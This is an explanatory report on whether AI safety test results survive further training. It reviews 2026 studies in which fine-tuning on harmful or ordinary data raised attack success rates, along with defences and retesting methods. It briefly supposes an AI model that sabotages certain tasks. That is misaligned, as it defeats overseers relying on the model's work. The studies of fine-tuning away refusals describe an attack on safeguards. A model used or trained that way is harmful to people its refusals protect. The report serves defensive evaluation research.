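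Keeping test scenarios private is difficult because OpenAI needs details of a failure to repair it. If an assessor finds that a model will sabotage a certain kind of task and shares those details, OpenAI can train on them. The assessor could divide its scenarios into two groups covering different situations and give OpenAI only the first. Suppose the model's violation rate then falls from 12% to 1% on the first group but only from 11% to 9% on the second. That would suggest that OpenAI had repaired the disclosed cases without changing the general behaviour very much. If both rates fell to 1%, the repair would look far more convincing.

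Assessors also need to be free to publish what they find. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the new programme began. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a version without some of the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. Because METR had received sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. A company has legitimate reasons to check for trade secrets or dangerous details, but if the November agreements also let OpenAI block conclusions, the public could see only the favourable results.

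## Does a passing score survive further training?

A safety score applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. Developers often train a model further after it passes, for example to improve its coding, and companies that use the model may fine-tune it on their own data. This training changes the same weights that safety fine-tuning adjusted, so the new model may miss the target even if nobody intended to make it less safe.

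### Harmful data and ordinary data

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three chat models separately on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, on about 7,500 school maths problems and on a large set of database queries. They then tested each model on HEx-PHI's harmful instructions. These are the attack success rates before training and after 20 epochs, or passes through the data:

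| Model | Before | Harmful data | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 100% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 100% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 100% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

Harmful data had most of its effect early, raising the Llama model's rate to 95.5% within five epochs. Ordinary data raised the rate more slowly, to 7.6% with maths and 28.5% with code after five epochs. With either kind of ordinary data, a model that had met a 2% target would no longer meet it.

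A small amount of ordinary data can sometimes undo safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report that attack success rates rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7% after models were trained on 100 harmless examples. In a comparable test of general ability, accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so a developer who checked only that the model still worked could miss the loss of safety.

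Further training can make a model less safe even after harmful examples are removed from the data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that the risk also depends on the change in behaviour that training requires, although the existing harmless datasets they tested did comparatively modest damage.

### Why maths lessons affect refusals

Zhang and colleagues compared the changes to a model's weights that would make it safer with those that would improve its maths or code. The safety changes were concentrated in a few directions. In the Llama model, the top ten directions accounted for 85% of the variation in the safety changes, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for code. The maths and code changes also tended to point away from the safety changes, so training on either gradually weakened refusals.

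Guo and colleagues doubt that this conflict is the main cause. Models trained on examples selected to conflict little with safety lost about as much safety as models trained on random examples. They think fine-tuning mostly disturbs the last steps between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. In the model they examined, the internal signal for refusing was still present after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying had become stronger.

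If they are right, the damage should be easy to repair, and their results support this. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the model's response with a refusal-style opening could halve the attack success rate without any training. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that much of a model's safety depends on the first few words of its response.

### When ordinary training seems to make a model safer

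Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, got more mixed results. They fine-tuned four chat models for up to five epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on the new task, as a developer probably would. Llama Guard 3, a judge model, then graded the answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmark sets. These are the shares it marked as harmful:

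| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School maths | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with written reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Maths training appeared to make Qwen3-4B much safer and multiple-choice science training appeared to make it much less safe, but the second result is largely a measurement error. After training on questions with one-letter answers, the model also answered many safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard often marked these answers unsafe, even though a single letter can't explain how to build a weapon.

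A judge could just as easily mark every one-letter answer safe, and the score would then mean as little as the perfect score of the model that could hardly write Hausa.

Results depended on the benchmark and the judge, even when the answers made sense. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but more on a set of 500 unambiguously harmful prompts. In a separate experiment with general instructions, Llama-3.2-1B's harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs by Llama Guard's ratings, but the model complied with more of the requests by a second judge's ratings. Both results could be correct, since a model can comply with a dubious request and still give a safe answer.

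### How both findings can hold

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Three of them, including *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026), fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems.

| Study | Epochs | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | 1.5% | 14.5% |
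| Goel and colleagues | 20 | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Up to 5 | 5.1% | 6.9% |

All three found an increase, although they used different prompts and judges. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports a substantial loss of safety for this model on the same data. The apparent improvements come mostly from other models and tasks. Qwen3-4B started with a rate of 27.0%, so it had room to improve, whereas a model that starts at 0.3% has almost none.

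Some of the damage may also come from training runs that a developer would reject. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on maths made four of the five models worse at maths. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.6%. A developer would have little reason to release that checkpoint, so its attack success rate probably overstates the risk in practice. This supports Vishnubhotla and colleagues' argument that researchers should measure safety on models that have actually learned the new task. Failure to learn the task doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because their model became less safe while its maths accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.9% in five epochs.

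Zhang and colleagues found that attack success kept rising with more training, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm usually rose in the first two epochs and then fell. They don't know why it fell. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and Guo and colleagues found that LoRA delays the early collapse. But Goel and colleagues also used LoRA for their main results, so it can't be the whole explanation.

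Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less safe, but its effect on a particular model is hard to predict. A developer can't assume that unsafe behavior will increase by a typical amount, or that the model will recover in later epochs.

### Adding safety examples

A simple defence is to mix safety examples into the new training data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added between 50 and 1,000 of them to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained Llama 2 7B for three epochs. They compared random examples with a selection of refusals spread evenly across types of harm. The attack success rates on another benchmark, SALAD-Bench, were:

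| Safety examples added | Random | Selected refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 58% | About 58% |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples lowered the rate by less than two percentage points with either method, while over-refusal on XSTest rose noticeably as the researchers added more. A developer could increase the number gradually, measure both rates each time and stop when the gain in safety no longer justifies the extra refusals.

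Mixing in safety examples also protects less well over long training runs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with harmful data, Llama's attack success rate under this defence rose from 25.4% after five epochs to 64.7% after 20. With code, the rate after 20 epochs was 38.5%, not much lower than the 45.0% without the defence. Three methods that used safety examples in more elaborate ways did better, but they also weakened with further training.

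### Limiting the updates

Other defences restrict how training can change the model. Zhang and colleagues' method, SPF, uses a single example of a refusal to estimate which direction of change makes the model safer. If a training update conflicts with that direction, SPF removes the conflicting part. For example, if an update would move the model towards better maths and away from refusing, SPF would keep the first movement and remove the second.

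After five epochs on harmful data, Llama's attack success rate was 1.9% with SPF and 95.5% without it. Maths accuracy was almost the same with SPF (84.7%) as without it (84.9%). Mistral's attack success rate was 23.6% before any of this training and fell to 1.8% with maths data. A drop this large should be followed by an over-refusal test.

Goel and colleagues adjust the limit according to an estimate of risk. A probe of the model's internal activity or a judge model gives each batch of training examples a risk score from 0 to 1. The training objective then combines two goals, learning the new answers and staying close to the original model:

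weight on staying close = 0.1 + 0.8 × risk

Each batch's weight is split between staying close and learning, depending on the batch's estimated risk. A batch with no estimated risk gets 0.1 on staying close and 0.9 on learning, while the riskiest batch gets the reverse.

On harmful data, this defence reduced attack success from about 97% to between 1.7% and 9.1% across five models, close to their starting rates. It was less effective against damage from ordinary data. After maths training, Phi-3.5-mini still gave harmful answers 19.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% without the defence and 1.4% before training. One likely reason is that maths problems look harmless, so the limit stays loose while training on them gradually weakens the model's refusals.

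Staying close to the original model should also keep over-refusal near its earlier level, whether high or low. Goel and colleagues found only small losses of helpfulness on general instructions, but this is weak evidence about over-refusal because few of those instructions resemble harmful requests.

A defence can also fail on a particular model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts the LoRA weights after training to bring them closer to the original safety training. In the safest version of Qwen3-8B that SafeLoRA produced after science training, harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 6.6% and accuracy fell from 77.7% to 67.8%. The developer therefore also has to test the model after applying the defence.

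### What to test again

After any further training, a developer should repeat the tests for violations, attacks and over-refusal on the exact checkpoint they plan to release, using more than one benchmark and judge. If they add tools or a new language, the tests should cover those too.

Testers also need to check that the answers still make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of a fine-tuned model's answers, which is how poorly another language model predicts them, in every safety test. If perplexity rises sharply, someone should read the answers before trusting the judge's scores. For a model that now gives only short answers, the researchers suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of its new task.

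The original target may be too loose to detect damage from further training. Suppose the target is a violation rate of 2%, and a model gives 5 bad answers to 1,000 prompts before it learns a new task and 18 afterwards. The model still passes, but it gives bad answers more than three times as often. The increase would exceed a limit set relative to the earlier rate, such as a rise of no more than half a percentage point.

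Comparing the two models prompt by prompt shows more than comparing their totals. If 15 answers went from safe to unsafe and 2 went the other way, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 400 times, assuming that changes in either direction were equally likely. The developer can then read those 15 answers to see what they have in common. Entesari and Fazlyab, who use a chance constraint to limit the share of prompts that worsen, point out that a relative measure separates damage caused by fine-tuning from the difficulty of the prompt.

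A relative limit also suits companies that fine-tune somebody else's model. They usually can't repeat the developer's private tests, but they can test the model with their own prompts before and after training. Much of the judge's error cancels out when they compare the two results, as it does in MLCommons' relative grades, but not if one version answers in paragraphs and the other in single letters.

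The new model should still have to meet the original target, and the developer should compare every later version with the one that first passed.

### From small open models to large production models

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which researchers fine-tuned on narrow tasks. These models had sometimes received little safety training. Guo and colleagues, for example, examined a checkpoint safety-trained on the research dataset Align-10k. A large company's model has probably had far more safety training, and the company can keep adding safety data as it teaches the model new skills. The small-model results are therefore a poor guide to how much a production model's violation rate would rise.

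Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5, a commercial model, with a small amount of harmful data and less than $0.20 of training. Commercial models therefore haven't always been immune to harmful fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly fine-tuning on ordinary data would affect a current model.

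Size alone may not protect a model much. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B became more harmful on three of the four tasks and Llama-3.2-1B on all four, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, while companies now do much of their later training with reinforcement learning, which could affect safety differently. A developer of a large model can measure the effect of further training by running the same safety tests before and after each stage.
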